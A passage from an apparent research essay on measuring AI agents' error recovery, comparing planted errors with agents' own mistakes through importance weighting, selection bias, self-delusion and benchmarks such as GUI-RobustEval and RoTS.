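The choice of planted errors can also reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose a second agent recovers from 70% of routine errors and 50% of errors at weak spots. It recovers from 68% of the errors in the experimenter's set, compared with 83% for the first agent. But if 31% of each agent's own errors are routine and 69% are at weak spots, the second agent recovers from 56.2% of its own errors and the first from 41.7%.

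Planted errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose an agent recovers from 80% of slips, such as a mistyped option, and from 10% of outages, in which it has shut down a service it needs. An experimenter who plants slips and outages in equal numbers will measure a recovery rate of 45%. But if 95% of the agent's own errors are slips and 5% are outages, it recovers from 76.5% of them. Experimenters who include many severe failures to make a test demanding could easily underestimate the recovery rate in this way.

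### How much recovery varies in practice

Recovery rates differ widely between types of error. Bu and colleagues sorted the mistakes in their desktop tests into 11 types and reported an average success rate for each. Agents completed the task after 45.4% of typing errors but after only 12.7% of errors in which the agent worked on the wrong file, cell range or other target. The edit to `display.py` would be of the second type. The lowest rate, 11.1%, was for failing to stop when the task was finished or impossible.

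A rough calculation from these figures, weighting each type by how often it occurred, gives an average success rate of 30.8%. An experimenter who planted equal numbers of all 11 types would measure 27.7%. The gap is about 3 points, well below the bound of almost 8, because some of the overrepresented types are easy and others are hard. An experimenter who planted only the four simplest types (wrong button, badly aimed click, action without effect, and typing error) would measure about 40%. The calculation assumes that planted errors of each type are as hard as natural ones, and it counts some mistakes more than once because Bu and colleagues gave them several labels.

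Recovery also depends on how long the agent has been building on its mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks when it took control one step after the mistake and 33.5% when it took control five steps after. An experimenter who plants the right types of error but always hands over control immediately would therefore overestimate the recovery rate.

Natural errors in coding tasks resemble the example with slips and outages. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026), a company blog post, covers about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs by eight models. Command-line errors were the most common type, at 37%, and the agents recovered from 85% of them. They recovered from only 35% of network errors, which were rare. Many of the network errors came from infrastructure that the agents could not repair, not from the agents' own mistakes. The recovery rates are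 for individual errors, as classified by a language model, so an agent could recover from an error and still fail the task. Command-line errors usually produce a message, which makes them easy to notice and count. A silent edit to the wrong file is harder to find, so the analysis may have missed many of the errors that agents struggle with most.

### Reweighting planted errors

An experimenter who knows *d* can correct the average without collecting new data. The method is importance weighting, which gives each trial the weight

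$$w(s)=\frac{d(s)}{q(s)}.$$

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) describes the same ratio as the most common way to adapt a trained model to a new distribution of inputs. In the example with the weak spot, routine trials get a weight of 0.310/0.9 = 0.345, and weak-spot trials get 0.690/0.1 = 6.90. The weighted average is

$$0.9\times0.345\times0.9 \;+\; 0.1\times6.90\times0.2 \;=\; 0.417,$$

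which is the recovery rate for the agent's own errors. The weights also determine the direction of the original discrepancy. Their average under *q* is 1, so

$$R_d-R_q=\mathrm{Cov}_q(w,r).$$

The recovery rate measured on planted errors is too high when the experimenter has underrepresented the hard states and too low when the experimenter has underrepresented the easy ones. In the first case, the states with high weights are those the agent is less likely to recover from.

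The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few trials carry most of the weight. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}.$$

In the example, $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$ is about 4.86, so 1,000 trials are about as informative as 206 trials on the agent's own errors. The 100 weak-spot trials carry 69% of the weight, and the other 900 provide little information about where the agent struggles. According to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), guarantees for importance-weighted training under covariate shift require this same average of squared weights to be finite, and in practice it often isn't.

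It is better to plant errors in the right proportions from the start. To keep bias low, Arlat and colleagues recommended statistical sampling from the faults expected in operation. Reweighting the results of 900 routine trials and 100 at weak spots gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Running 310 routine trials and 690 at weak spots requires no weights and reduces the standard error to about 1.2 points. In *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) studied how to estimate the share of faults a system handles by dividing the faults into classes and sampling from each.

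Agent developers could divide the work in the same way. They would use ordinary runs to estimate how often each class of error occurs, and planted errors to measure recovery within each class. Planting errors is most useful for classes so rare that ordinary runs produce few examples. But if the estimated shares are wrong, the overall recovery rate will be wrong too. If 60% of the agent's mistakes came from weak spots instead of 69%, its recovery rate would be 48%, not 41.7%. Mistakes that nobody notices in the ordinary runs would also distort the shares.

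### States the experimenter never plants

Importance weighting requires *q*(*s*) to be above zero wherever *d*(*s*) is. In *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023) warn that reweighting can perform poorly when this condition fails or the ratios are large. They propose weighting both training and test examples when building a classifier, which may improve the classifier but can't replace missing measurements of recovery.

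Suppose the experimenter plants only routine errors, and the measured recovery rate is 90%. It stays at 90% whether the experimenter runs 100 trials or 100,000. Reweighting the trials doesn't help either, because none of them include the errors that the agent recovers from less often.

The experimenter can still say how much remains unknown. If a share *m* of the agent's own errors lies outside the tested states, and the correctly weighted recovery rate inside them is $R_c$, then

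$$(1-m)R_c \;\le\; R_d \;\le\; (1-m)R_c+m.$$

With *m* = 0.69 and $R_c$ = 0.9, the agent's recovery rate on its own errors could be anywhere from 27.9% to 96.9%. Only trials in new states, or an argument that those states resemble the tested ones, can narrow this range.

### Does it matter who made the mistake?

So far, *r* has been the same function for planted errors and the agent's own. There is a strong argument for this in language models, provided the state includes everything that affects the outcome. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, calculates next-token probabilities from its weights and the tokens in its context. It has no separate memory of having chosen those tokens, so if an experimenter pastes in exactly the text the model would have written, the probabilities are the same apart from tiny rounding differences.

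A model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache while it generates text, but it can recompute them from the tokens. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to keep agents' training runs going after hardware failures. When the process serving the model crashes, a replacement rebuilds the cache from the logged tokens and continues the run. An agent that continues from a mistake pasted into its context is in much the same position as one that has just been restarted this way.

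If the environment is also identical, each action has the same chance of each reply in both runs, so the two runs have the same distribution of futures and the same chance of recovery. An experimenter who finds different recovery rates in states that look identical should therefore check what the state description omits.

Chat models receive role labels, which are tokens that mark whether the user or the model wrote each passage. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that moving an error from the model's turn to the user's can change whether the model corrects it. Because the labels are part of the input, the two versions are different states even though the error is word for word the same.

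A history written by an experimenter can also differ from a real one because it lacks the agent's reasoning. Many models write out private reasoning before they act. In the invoice run, the agent might have written several paragraphs arguing that `display.py` does the rounding. If the real agent keeps these paragraphs in its context, but the experimenter writes only the edit and a one-line explanation, the agent may abandon that diagnosis more easily. If the agent's software always deletes old reasoning, leaving it out makes no difference.

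Formatting can change as well. When Lauffer and colleagues switch from the student to the expert mid-run, they rewrite the system message, the prompts and the earlier tool calls in the expert's format. Bu and colleagues convert each recorded action into a standard form and then into the format of the agent under test. They acknowledge this limitation but argue that each agent's decline in success with error depth is still valid, because the conversion is the same at every depth. That argument does not apply to comparisons with the agent's own runs, which involve no conversion.

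### The environment's half of the state

A transcript also leaves out much of the environment. Zhou and colleagues write the state of a run after action *k* as

$$P_k=(L_k,F_k,R_k),$$

where $L_k$ is the text in the model's context, $F_k$ the file system and $R_k$ the running processes and their memory. A log of the run preserves only the text. Saving the repository with Git, a version-control program, usually misses installed packages and temporary files, and it misses running processes altogether. A snapshot of the file system also omits the processes. Zhou and colleagues therefore save the files and processes together, between two actions, and link them to the matching text.

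Injected errors easily break this match. If the edit to `display.py` is in the transcript but not in the repository, the agent may decide that the edit failed and either make it again or look elsewhere. Either way, it is responding to a contradiction that its own mistake would not have produced. Zhou and colleagues describe a somewhat similar real case, in which they injected an out-of-memory fault during a training run. The model treated the error message as part of the bug it was supposed to fix, changed its plan and never found the actual bug.

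Two environments can look the same to an agent and still differ. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the example of identical screenshots from two machines with different hidden configuration files. They study whether desktop agents can undo an error and return to an earlier state. To test for hidden differences, they replay the rest of a run that originally succeeded, and they count the earlier state as restored if the same actions still complete the task and the screens match. This test catches only differences that affect those actions, so it would miss, for example, a leftover file that none of the remaining steps uses.

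An agent's chance of recovery depends on the history it is given, even when the environment is identical. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which five models took over terminal tasks that another model, gpt-4o-mini, had failed. Letta started the models in the same damaged environments with no history, with a summary of the earlier actions, or with the full record. Performance was poor with no history, worse with the summary, and worst with the full record. A description such as "the repository after the failed run" therefore covers at least three states with different chances of recovery.

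The state should also include the number of turns left. An agent that takes over at turn 20 has 10 more turns if the limit is 30, and 60 if it is 80. Bu and colleagues allow 50 steps in total, including those replayed before the agent takes over, so an agent that takes over later has fewer steps left as well as more damage to repair. Arlat and colleagues faced a similar problem with machines. Their system might have handled some faults after the observation period ended, so their estimates of the share handled were always low.

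### Broad classes and detailed states

In practice, experimenters group states into classes such as "edited the wrong file". This brings back the problem of the source, because planted and natural errors in the same class may not be equally hard. Let $q_k$ and $d_k$ be the shares of planted and own errors in class *k*, and $r^q_k$ and $r^d_k$ the average chances of recovery from them. Then

$$R_q-R_d=\sum_k (q_k-d_k)\,r^q_k+\sum_k d_k\,(r^q_k-r^d_k).$$

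Reweighting the classes removes the first sum and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose the experimenter always hands control to the agent right after planting an error, and the agent then recovers from 50% of weak-spot errors instead of 20%. The reweighted recovery rate is 62.4%, still more than 20 points above the true 41.7%, because the planted errors at weak spots are easier to recover from than the ones the agent makes there itself.

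Describing the states in more detail shrinks the second sum but makes the weights more extreme. For example, an error state might be described by ten independent yes-or-no properties, such as whether the agent has edited more than one file or whether the tests pass. If each property holds for half of the planted errors and 80% of the agent's own, then $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$ is 1.36 for one property and 1.36¹⁰, or about 21.6, for all ten. The 1,000 planted errors then have an effective sample size of about 46. With 20 such properties, it falls to about two.

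*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* recommends reducing the number of features before reweighting, which keeps the effective sample larger. When estimating a recovery rate, this is safe only if the discarded features have little effect on the agent's chance of recovering. Developers can test this by splitting a class of error states, for example by how many turns the agent has spent on the wrong file, and checking whether the recovery rate differs between the groups.

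### Starting only from failed runs

Even a collection of only the agent's own errors can misrepresent them. Serious mistakes are easiest to find in failed runs, but a collection drawn only from those runs omits any mistake the agent corrected before completing the task.

A recovery rate measured on the failed runs themselves is zero by definition. Tsui has this problem when testing models on mistakes they had left uncorrected in their own answers, and notes that the models' success rate in the original condition is 0% by construction.

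Restarting the agent from these error states gives it another chance, but the collection still overrepresents hard states. Suppose each run contains one mistake and fails exactly when the agent doesn't recover from it. A state then enters the collection in proportion to *d*(*s*)(1 − *r*(*s*)), and the recovery rate after a restart is

$$R_{\text{failed}}=\frac{\sum_s d(s)\bigl(1-r(s)\bigr)r(s)}{1-R_d}=R_d-\frac{\mathrm{Var}_d(r)}{1-R_d}.$$

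In the example with the weak spot, the variance is 0.105, so the measured rate is 23.7% instead of 41.7%. Errors at the weak spot make up 69% of all the agent's errors but 95% of those in failed runs. There is no bias if every state is equally hard. At the other extreme, if the agent and its environment are fully deterministic, each restart repeats the original failure and the measured rate is zero.

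The main test by Hu and colleagues, in which desktop agents resume from their own failures, selects error states this way. Its low success rates therefore probably understate the agents' recovery rates over all their own mistakes. They are still a fair measure of how often a second attempt can rescue a run that has already failed.

When the errors come from another model, the bias depends on whether the same states are hard for both models. Letta's collection contains the states that gpt-4o-mini failed to recover from. If these are also hard for the stronger models, those models will recover less often than they would from all of gpt-4o-mini's mistakes. The selection also affects the tasks. The five models averaged 26.3% on the original set of tasks and 11.2% when they took over failed runs, but the second set excluded tasks that gpt-4o-mini had solved. Some of the drop may therefore come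 from harder tasks rather than from the damage left by the failed runs. The comparison between the three kinds of history avoids this problem because it uses the same failed runs each time.

Selecting successful runs has the opposite effect. In the weak-spot example, restarting only from mistakes that the agent had originally overcome would give a recovery rate of 66.9%. Bang and colleagues make a related selection, keeping only successful runs that succeed again every time the actions are replayed, and then drive the agent off course. The replays help them tell whether the agent has restored an earlier state. But this selection also limits the test to tasks the agent can do in a predictable environment, whereas many of its own mistakes probably happen on tasks it finds hard.

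To avoid both biases, researchers have to look for errors in every run. Snorkel AI did this and found that agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful runs and 73.5% of those in failed ones. The company concludes that recovery is what separates success from failure. This conclusion is partly circular, because an error the agent never recovers from is often the reason the run failed.

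## Why a model's own errors lead to different states than injected errors

Even if an experimenter plants the edit to `display.py` so that the file matches what the agent's own mistake would produce, the agent may be in a different state. Its history may contain different reasoning, the amount of later work that depends on the edit may differ, and the choice of file may be one the agent usually gets right or one it often gets wrong. There are several arguments that these differences are systematic. Most imply that agents recover less often from their own errors than from planted ones, but each has a serious objection.

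### Errors cluster at hard decisions

An agent makes most of its mistakes on decisions it finds hard, and to correct a mistake it often has to make the same decision again. If the coding agent can't tell from the code which file rounds the amounts, it may choose the wrong file at turn 8 and, for the same reason, miss the mistake at turn 9.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the agent gets a decision wrong with probability *p*, which varies from one decision to the next with mean $\bar p$. After a mistake it decides again, with the same chance of being wrong, so it recovers with probability 1 − *p*. Mistakes planted at random decisions then have an average recovery rate of $1-\bar p$. The agent's own mistakes occur in proportion to *p*, so their average is

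$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = 1-\bar p-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}.$$

If *p* is 2% at nine out of ten decisions and 40% at the tenth, the agent recovers from 94.2% of planted mistakes and 71.8% of its own. The agent gets a fresh second try in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from where the mistakes occur. In practice the gap could be wider, because when the agent picks the wrong file, its first seven turns have often already pointed it in the wrong direction.

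Common injection methods insert mistakes at decisions that were originally correct. *Aegis* (2025), which generates labelled failures of multi-agent systems, starts with successful runs and corrupts chosen steps. *Agentic-DPO* inserts a wrong tool call before a randomly chosen step of an expert's run.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then gave it a chance to change its answer. When they had replaced its answer with the wrong one, the model changed it 74.5% of the time. When they showed it its real answer, it changed it 8.8% of the time. The model therefore corrected most of the planted mistakes, but it would never have made those mistakes itself.

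However, a model is also least sure about hard decisions, and may be more willing to reconsider them. In their main experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two latitudes belonged to a city. The less probability a model had given its first answer, the more often it changed that answer. When they hid the first answer and told the model that another model, no better than chance, disagreed, it usually switched if its confidence had been below 77% and usually kept its answer if its confidence had been higher. An agent that was unsure when it chose `display.py` might therefore be easy to correct. But the experiment offered only two options, so abandoning the wrong answer always gave the right one, whereas an agent that abandons `display.py` in a repository of 200 files still has to find `totals.py`.

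Agents undo many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 natural errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents undid 54.8% of their errors without help on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, and 32.8% on a set of website tasks. The OSWorld rates ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even in runs where the agent undid every error, it completed only 60.0% of the tasks.

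Their results also suggest that models have different weaknesses. They looked at tasks on which three models had all made errors and at least one had undone all of its own. All three had done so on only 7.8% of these tasks, and just one on 52.9%. Each model was dealing with its own mistakes, so some may have made easier ones. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an agent's recovery from another model's errors is a good guide to its recovery from its own.

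### Own errors are likely text

An agent samples its actions from its own probabilities, so most of its errors are actions it was reasonably likely to take. Suppose the coding agent mistakenly edits `display.py` in one run out of ten and the file that stores the shop's logo in one out of 10,000. If an experimenter inserts the logo edit, the agent reads a history it would almost never have produced, and it may notice the mistake immediately because the edit is so out of place. With `display.py`, whatever made the agent choose the file may also make the edit look right on rereading.

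An odd history can also make an agent perform worse for reasons unrelated to the mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* when they tried to plant wrong answers in histories that included written reasoning. If they changed only the answer, it contradicted the correct reasoning above it, and they worried that they would be testing how the model resolves contradictions. If they removed the reasoning, the models stopped reasoning in later turns, even though they were still instructed to. Unlikely text can therefore raise or lower the recovery rate, so this argument alone doesn't predict which kind of error is harder to recover from.

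An error's source also doesn't reliably show how likely the model was to make it. Over hundreds of steps, an agent will sometimes sample an action to which it gave a 1% chance, and it may reject that action as soon as it rereads it. Experimenters can also choose plausible mistakes to inject, as *Agentic-DPO* does with its wrong but legal tool calls. One method in *Aegis* alters an agent's input so that the agent writes the faulty action itself. This makes the wording natural, but the action was likely only given the altered input. An agent that later reads the action after the normal input might see no reason for it.

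Unlikely wording in injected errors is probably the easiest difference to remove. Experimenters with access to the model's probabilities can calculate how likely each injected action is and discard those the agent would hardly ever take.

### Past actions become evidence

After an agent makes a mistake, its history often contains reasons to think it was right. By turn 20 of the invoice run, the agent has written a dozen turns that treat `display.py` as the file to fix. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a more basic problem called self-delusion, in which a model trained to predict an expert's behaviour can treat its own actions as evidence about facts that only the expert knew.

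In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. In these records, the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the chance is one half.

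Let *θ* be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what the model observes afterwards. A model that treats its own action as if the expert had taken it calculates

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

whereas the correct calculation for an action it chose itself is

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The notation do(*a*) means that the model chose the action without knowing *θ*. The two formulas differ only in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the chance that an expert who knew *θ* would have taken this action. The formula with do(*a*) omits this factor because the model's own guess is not evidence about *θ*, as an expert's action would be.

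Suppose the invoice fault is equally likely to be in `display.py` or `totals.py`, and that programmers in the training data edited the right file 95% of the time. The agent chooses `display.py` effectively at random. A test then gives a result that is four times as likely if the fault is in `totals.py`. The correct probability that the fault is in `display.py` is then 20%. A model that treats its own edit as equally strong evidence as a programmer's would assign a probability of 83% and continue as before.

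The effect can build up over a run. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their simulated expert knows the best lever and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies by six the odds that the pulled lever, rather than any given other, is the best one. If the pull pays nothing, that counts against the lever and divides the odds by three, but they still double overall. In two of the three runs shown, this model settled on a wrong lever, in one case pulling it 19 times out of 20. When the model treated its pulls as its own choices, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs.

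Self-delusion has a different cause from covariate shift. If a learner can copy the expert exactly, DAgger improves little on ordinary cloning, but the delusion remains however much data the learner has, because the records omit knowledge the expert used, as with the programmer who learned the faulty file's name from a phone call. Ortega and colleagues still propose a remedy that resembles DAgger, in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the action they would have taken. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tested another remedy in a game where the expert knows the code to a padlock and enters it correctly the first time. A model trained on the expert's games has no way to predict the part of the code that changes from game to game, but it behaves as if its guess had worked. Fine-tuning the model on its own attempts reduced this delusion.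 Developers who train agents on their own runs may be reducing it in the same way.

Ortega and colleagues also note that self-delusion is negligible when the model's observations reveal the hidden fact. A coding agent can read the files and run the tests, which usually shows where the fault is, so self-delusion should be weaker in coding tasks and strongest in tasks with little feedback.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

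Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of past errors in a task that requires no planning. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

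To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, so the length of the history was not the only problem. They call this effect self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but also became less accurate as the share of errors grew. Larger models handled long histories better but were no less sensitive to the errors in them.

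Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem privately before they answer, behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer rather than a likely continuation, or that earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the software deleted their old reasoning. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

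Other remedies were less successful. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to check their previous total helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks soon filled the context window. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but this method suits a repository much less than a running total, where one number summarises everything so far.

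These results should apply less to the reasoning models now common in agents, but Kumaran and colleagues found a related bias in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, as well as in ordinary models. In their latitude experiment, they either showed the model's first answer in the second prompt or replaced it with "xx". Averaged over different kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. The bias largely disappeared when they attributed the displayed answer to another model.

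Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed runs. They estimate that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. These estimates are rough because they depend on how annotators described each failure. It is often hard to tell whether an agent repeated a mistake because the mistake was in its history or because the task was still just as hard.

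All this leaves a large gap in the argument that a model's own errors differ from injected ones. Sinha and colleagues injected the errors in their main experiment, and the models still conditioned on them. The history will therefore affect a model differently after its own error than after an injected one only if the two histories differ, for example because the experimenter left out the agent's reasoning. The accuracy measure in that experiment also counts new mistakes, so it does not show how often a model repairs an old one.

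An agent's history can also help it recover. Duan and colleagues looked at pairs of errors in the same run where the agent had undone the first before making the second. The agent undid the second error in 76.0% of pairs in which both errors were of the same type, compared with 47.5% of the other pairs. It may have reused its earlier fix. But the second error in a same-type pair is also more likely to be of a type the agent can undo, because the agent had already undone one like it.

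### Late discovery

Many of an agent's own errors become apparent only after it has done further work that depends on them. Hu and colleagues found a median of 17 steps between a mistake and its first explicit sign. An injected error, by contrast, is often only one step old when the test begins. In the easiest level of *ParaRecover*, for example, every error is in the round immediately before the agent takes over.

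Bu and colleagues designed GUI-RobustEval to measure the effect of this delay. They collected about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld. Human experts found the action that caused each failure, sorted these actions into 11 types, and corrected any unrelated mistakes that came before. The resulting 1,216 test cases differ in depth, the number of steps between the mistake and the point where the agent under test takes over. To set up a case, software restores the computer's starting state and replays the recorded actions. The agent under test then continues with the record as its history. The table shows, for some of the agents, the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs, and how often the agent recognised the error in its first thought after taking over.

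| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Recognised the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 58.8 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 50.3 |
| UI-TARS1.5-7B | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 33.9 |

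Success falls with depth for every agent in the table. Bu and colleagues suggest two causes: the computer's state moves further from the goal, and the recorded steps after the mistake mislead the new agent. Their test does not separate the two.

Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 in two ways, so it is unclear what its figures measure. In describing how they built the test, they write that software replays the mistake and then the next *d* steps, so at depth 0 the agent would take over immediately after the mistake. In describing the evaluation, they write that depth 0 contains only the verified correct steps, which would mean there is no mistake. If the second description is right, Qwen3-VL-Plus's 55.1% and GPT 5.1's 23.4% are not recovery rates, and the fall from depth 0 to depth 5 combines the effect of the mistake with the effect of the delay before the agent takes over. Comparing depths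 1 and 5 avoids this problem. Qwen3-VL-Plus's success rate falls by 27% between those depths, compared with 39% between depths 0 and 5. The percentage drops they print also need checking against the success rates. They give 53% for OpenCUA-32B, but a fall from 45.5 to 25.9 is 43%. Their 38% for RoTS-7B, another of their models, should round to 39%.

Bu and colleagues call these errors "policy-induced", but most of them were made by agents other than the one being tested. The cases pool failures from 12 agents, and every agent tested gets the same pool. GPT 5.1 and the Qwen3-VL models were not among the 12. OpenCUA-32B was, so some of the mistakes it was given may have been its own, but many more would have come from other agents. The fall with depth therefore shows that it is hard to take over a run some time after another agent's mistake. An agent that had made both the mistake and the later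 steps itself might do worse, because those steps would fit its own way of working, or better, because it would understand what they were for.

Duan and colleagues found that agents typically recognised their own errors about one step after making them. The median time to undo an error was two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, though some errors took up to 78 steps. These timings seem to contradict the idea that agents discover their errors late, but they include only errors that the agents undid, and the agents left 45% of their desktop errors in place. Hu and colleagues studied only failed runs, which biases their results in the opposite direction. The two sets of results are compatible if agents fix many errors quickly and carry most of the others to the end of the run.

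An experimenter can also choose the delay. The harder cases in *ParaRecover* include errors that are several rounds old. If delay is what makes a model's own errors hard, injected errors with the same delay should be about equally hard.

### Training on people's mistakes and models' mistakes

Bu and colleagues also tested whether the source of mistakes matters in training. Their method, called RoTS (Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis), generates examples of agents making and fixing mistakes:

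1. An agent attempts a task four times, and a language model judges which attempts succeeded.
2. In successful attempts, the method looks for fragile states, where a second model judges that few of the agent's sampled next actions are correct. It restarts the agent from one of these to produce new mistakes.
3. In failed attempts, another model locates the mistake and writes advice, based partly on what happened in other attempts at the same task. An agent then continues from the error state with this advice.
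4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 for 32 rounds, then filters out bad actions. Training teaches the model to produce only the remaining good ones, with the mistakes left in the history.

The second step collects mistakes where the agent is weak, which random injection would mostly miss. The method produced 800,000 training examples from 20,000 tasks. Of these examples, 10% contain a reflection, in which the agent recognises an error and says how it will correct it. RoTS-32B, trained on this data, completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks.

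Bu and colleagues compared sources of mistakes by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on four mixtures of 100,000 examples. The human examples came from AgentNet, a collection of recorded demonstrations in which people sometimes make and correct mistakes.

| Ordinary steps | Reflections (10% of examples) | Recognised the error | Completed the task after an error | Completed OSWorld tasks |
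|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human | On human mistakes | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human | On agents' mistakes | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| From RoTS | On agents' mistakes | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Reflections on agents' mistakes raised success after an error by nine percentage points, compared with about one point for reflections on human mistakes. But when reflections made up 30% of the examples instead of 10%, success on OSWorld fell from 21.4% to 14.8%, below the result with no reflections.

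This is good evidence that the choice of mistakes matters in training, but it doesn't compare own errors with injected ones. The human mistakes were natural, and the agents' mistakes came from OpenCUA-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-Plus rather than from the model being trained. The two sets of reflections also differed in more than the source of the mistakes, because human mistakes tended to be simpler and easier to spot at once, and a language model had rewritten the reasoning in the RoTS examples. GUI-RobustEval may favour RoTS too, because OpenCUA-7B and a UI-TARS model also supplied failures for that test. This last objection applies less to the smaller gain on OSWorld, from 16.1% to 18.8%.

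### Errors without a message

Many injected tool faults come with a message, such as a timeout or a malformed reply, from which the agent can tell that something has gone wrong and usually where. But when an agent misunderstands the task, its commands may all run normally, without any such message.

In one GUI-RobustEval task, the agent had to record processor statistics and save them in a file on the desktop. It entered a valid command from the wrong folder, so the computer created the file in the user's home directory and gave no warning. To notice the mistake, the agent would have had to check where the file was. Mistakes of this kind also leave the agent with a false belief, in this case that the file is on the desktop. A timeout doesn't, because it makes clear that there is no result.

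But many of a model's own errors are obvious. In one of the RoTS training examples, an agent has to set an image's hue to 5.5 but types the number without deleting the old one. The field then reads 55155.9, and the agent corrects it at the next step. Snorkel AI's data on coding agents also contain many command-line errors, most of which the agents overcame. Some injected faults, meanwhile, produce no visible sign, such as the swap of London for Manchester in a tool call. The useful distinction is therefore between errors that produce a visible sign and errors that don't. Injected errors will be easier on average only if experimenters mostly choose the visible kind.

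An agent may also fail to correct an error despite a visible sign of it. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two sets of tool-use tasks. A judging model found steps with explicit errors in 79% of runs on one set and 96% on the other, and the agent later corrected only 18.7% of those steps. Duan and colleagues may have found higher rates because they used different models and tasks or counted differently, but the low rate here suggests that weak models leave many errors in place even when another model can identify them from the record.

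### Predictions

If these arguments are right, an agent should recover less often from its own errors than from errors planted at random steps and tested immediately. The gap should be larger for agents whose error rate varies more between decisions, and smaller for reasoning models, which seem less affected by mistakes in their history. It should reverse if experimenters plant unusually severe errors or errors the agent cannot repair. If the planted errors are about as severe as the agent's own, finding no gap with random placement and immediate testing would count against the claim that weak spots matter much.

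Matching the planted errors to the agent's own should shrink the gap. An experimenter could separately vary where the error occurs (at a random step or at a decision the agent often gets wrong) and who writes it (the experimenter or the agent). The simple model of repeated decisions implies that matching the location alone will close much of the gap. To match the content as well, the experimenter can rerun the agent from turn 8 until it picks `display.py` itself, which takes about ten tries if it does so in 10% of runs. Continuing from a copy of the resulting text and environment should then give the same recovery rate as continuing the original run.

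Training on injected errors should improve an agent's recovery from similar injected errors more than its recovery from its own. Wu and colleagues' failure to teach self-correction with synthetic errors fits this prediction, as does the small benefit of human mistakes in the RoTS comparison. Transfer to the agent's own errors should improve when the training errors occur where the agent is weak and when the agent has built on them for several steps before the correction. Alternatively, recovery may be mostly a general habit of checking one's work. In that case, training on almost any error should help about equally, even if the error looks nothing like the agent's own.

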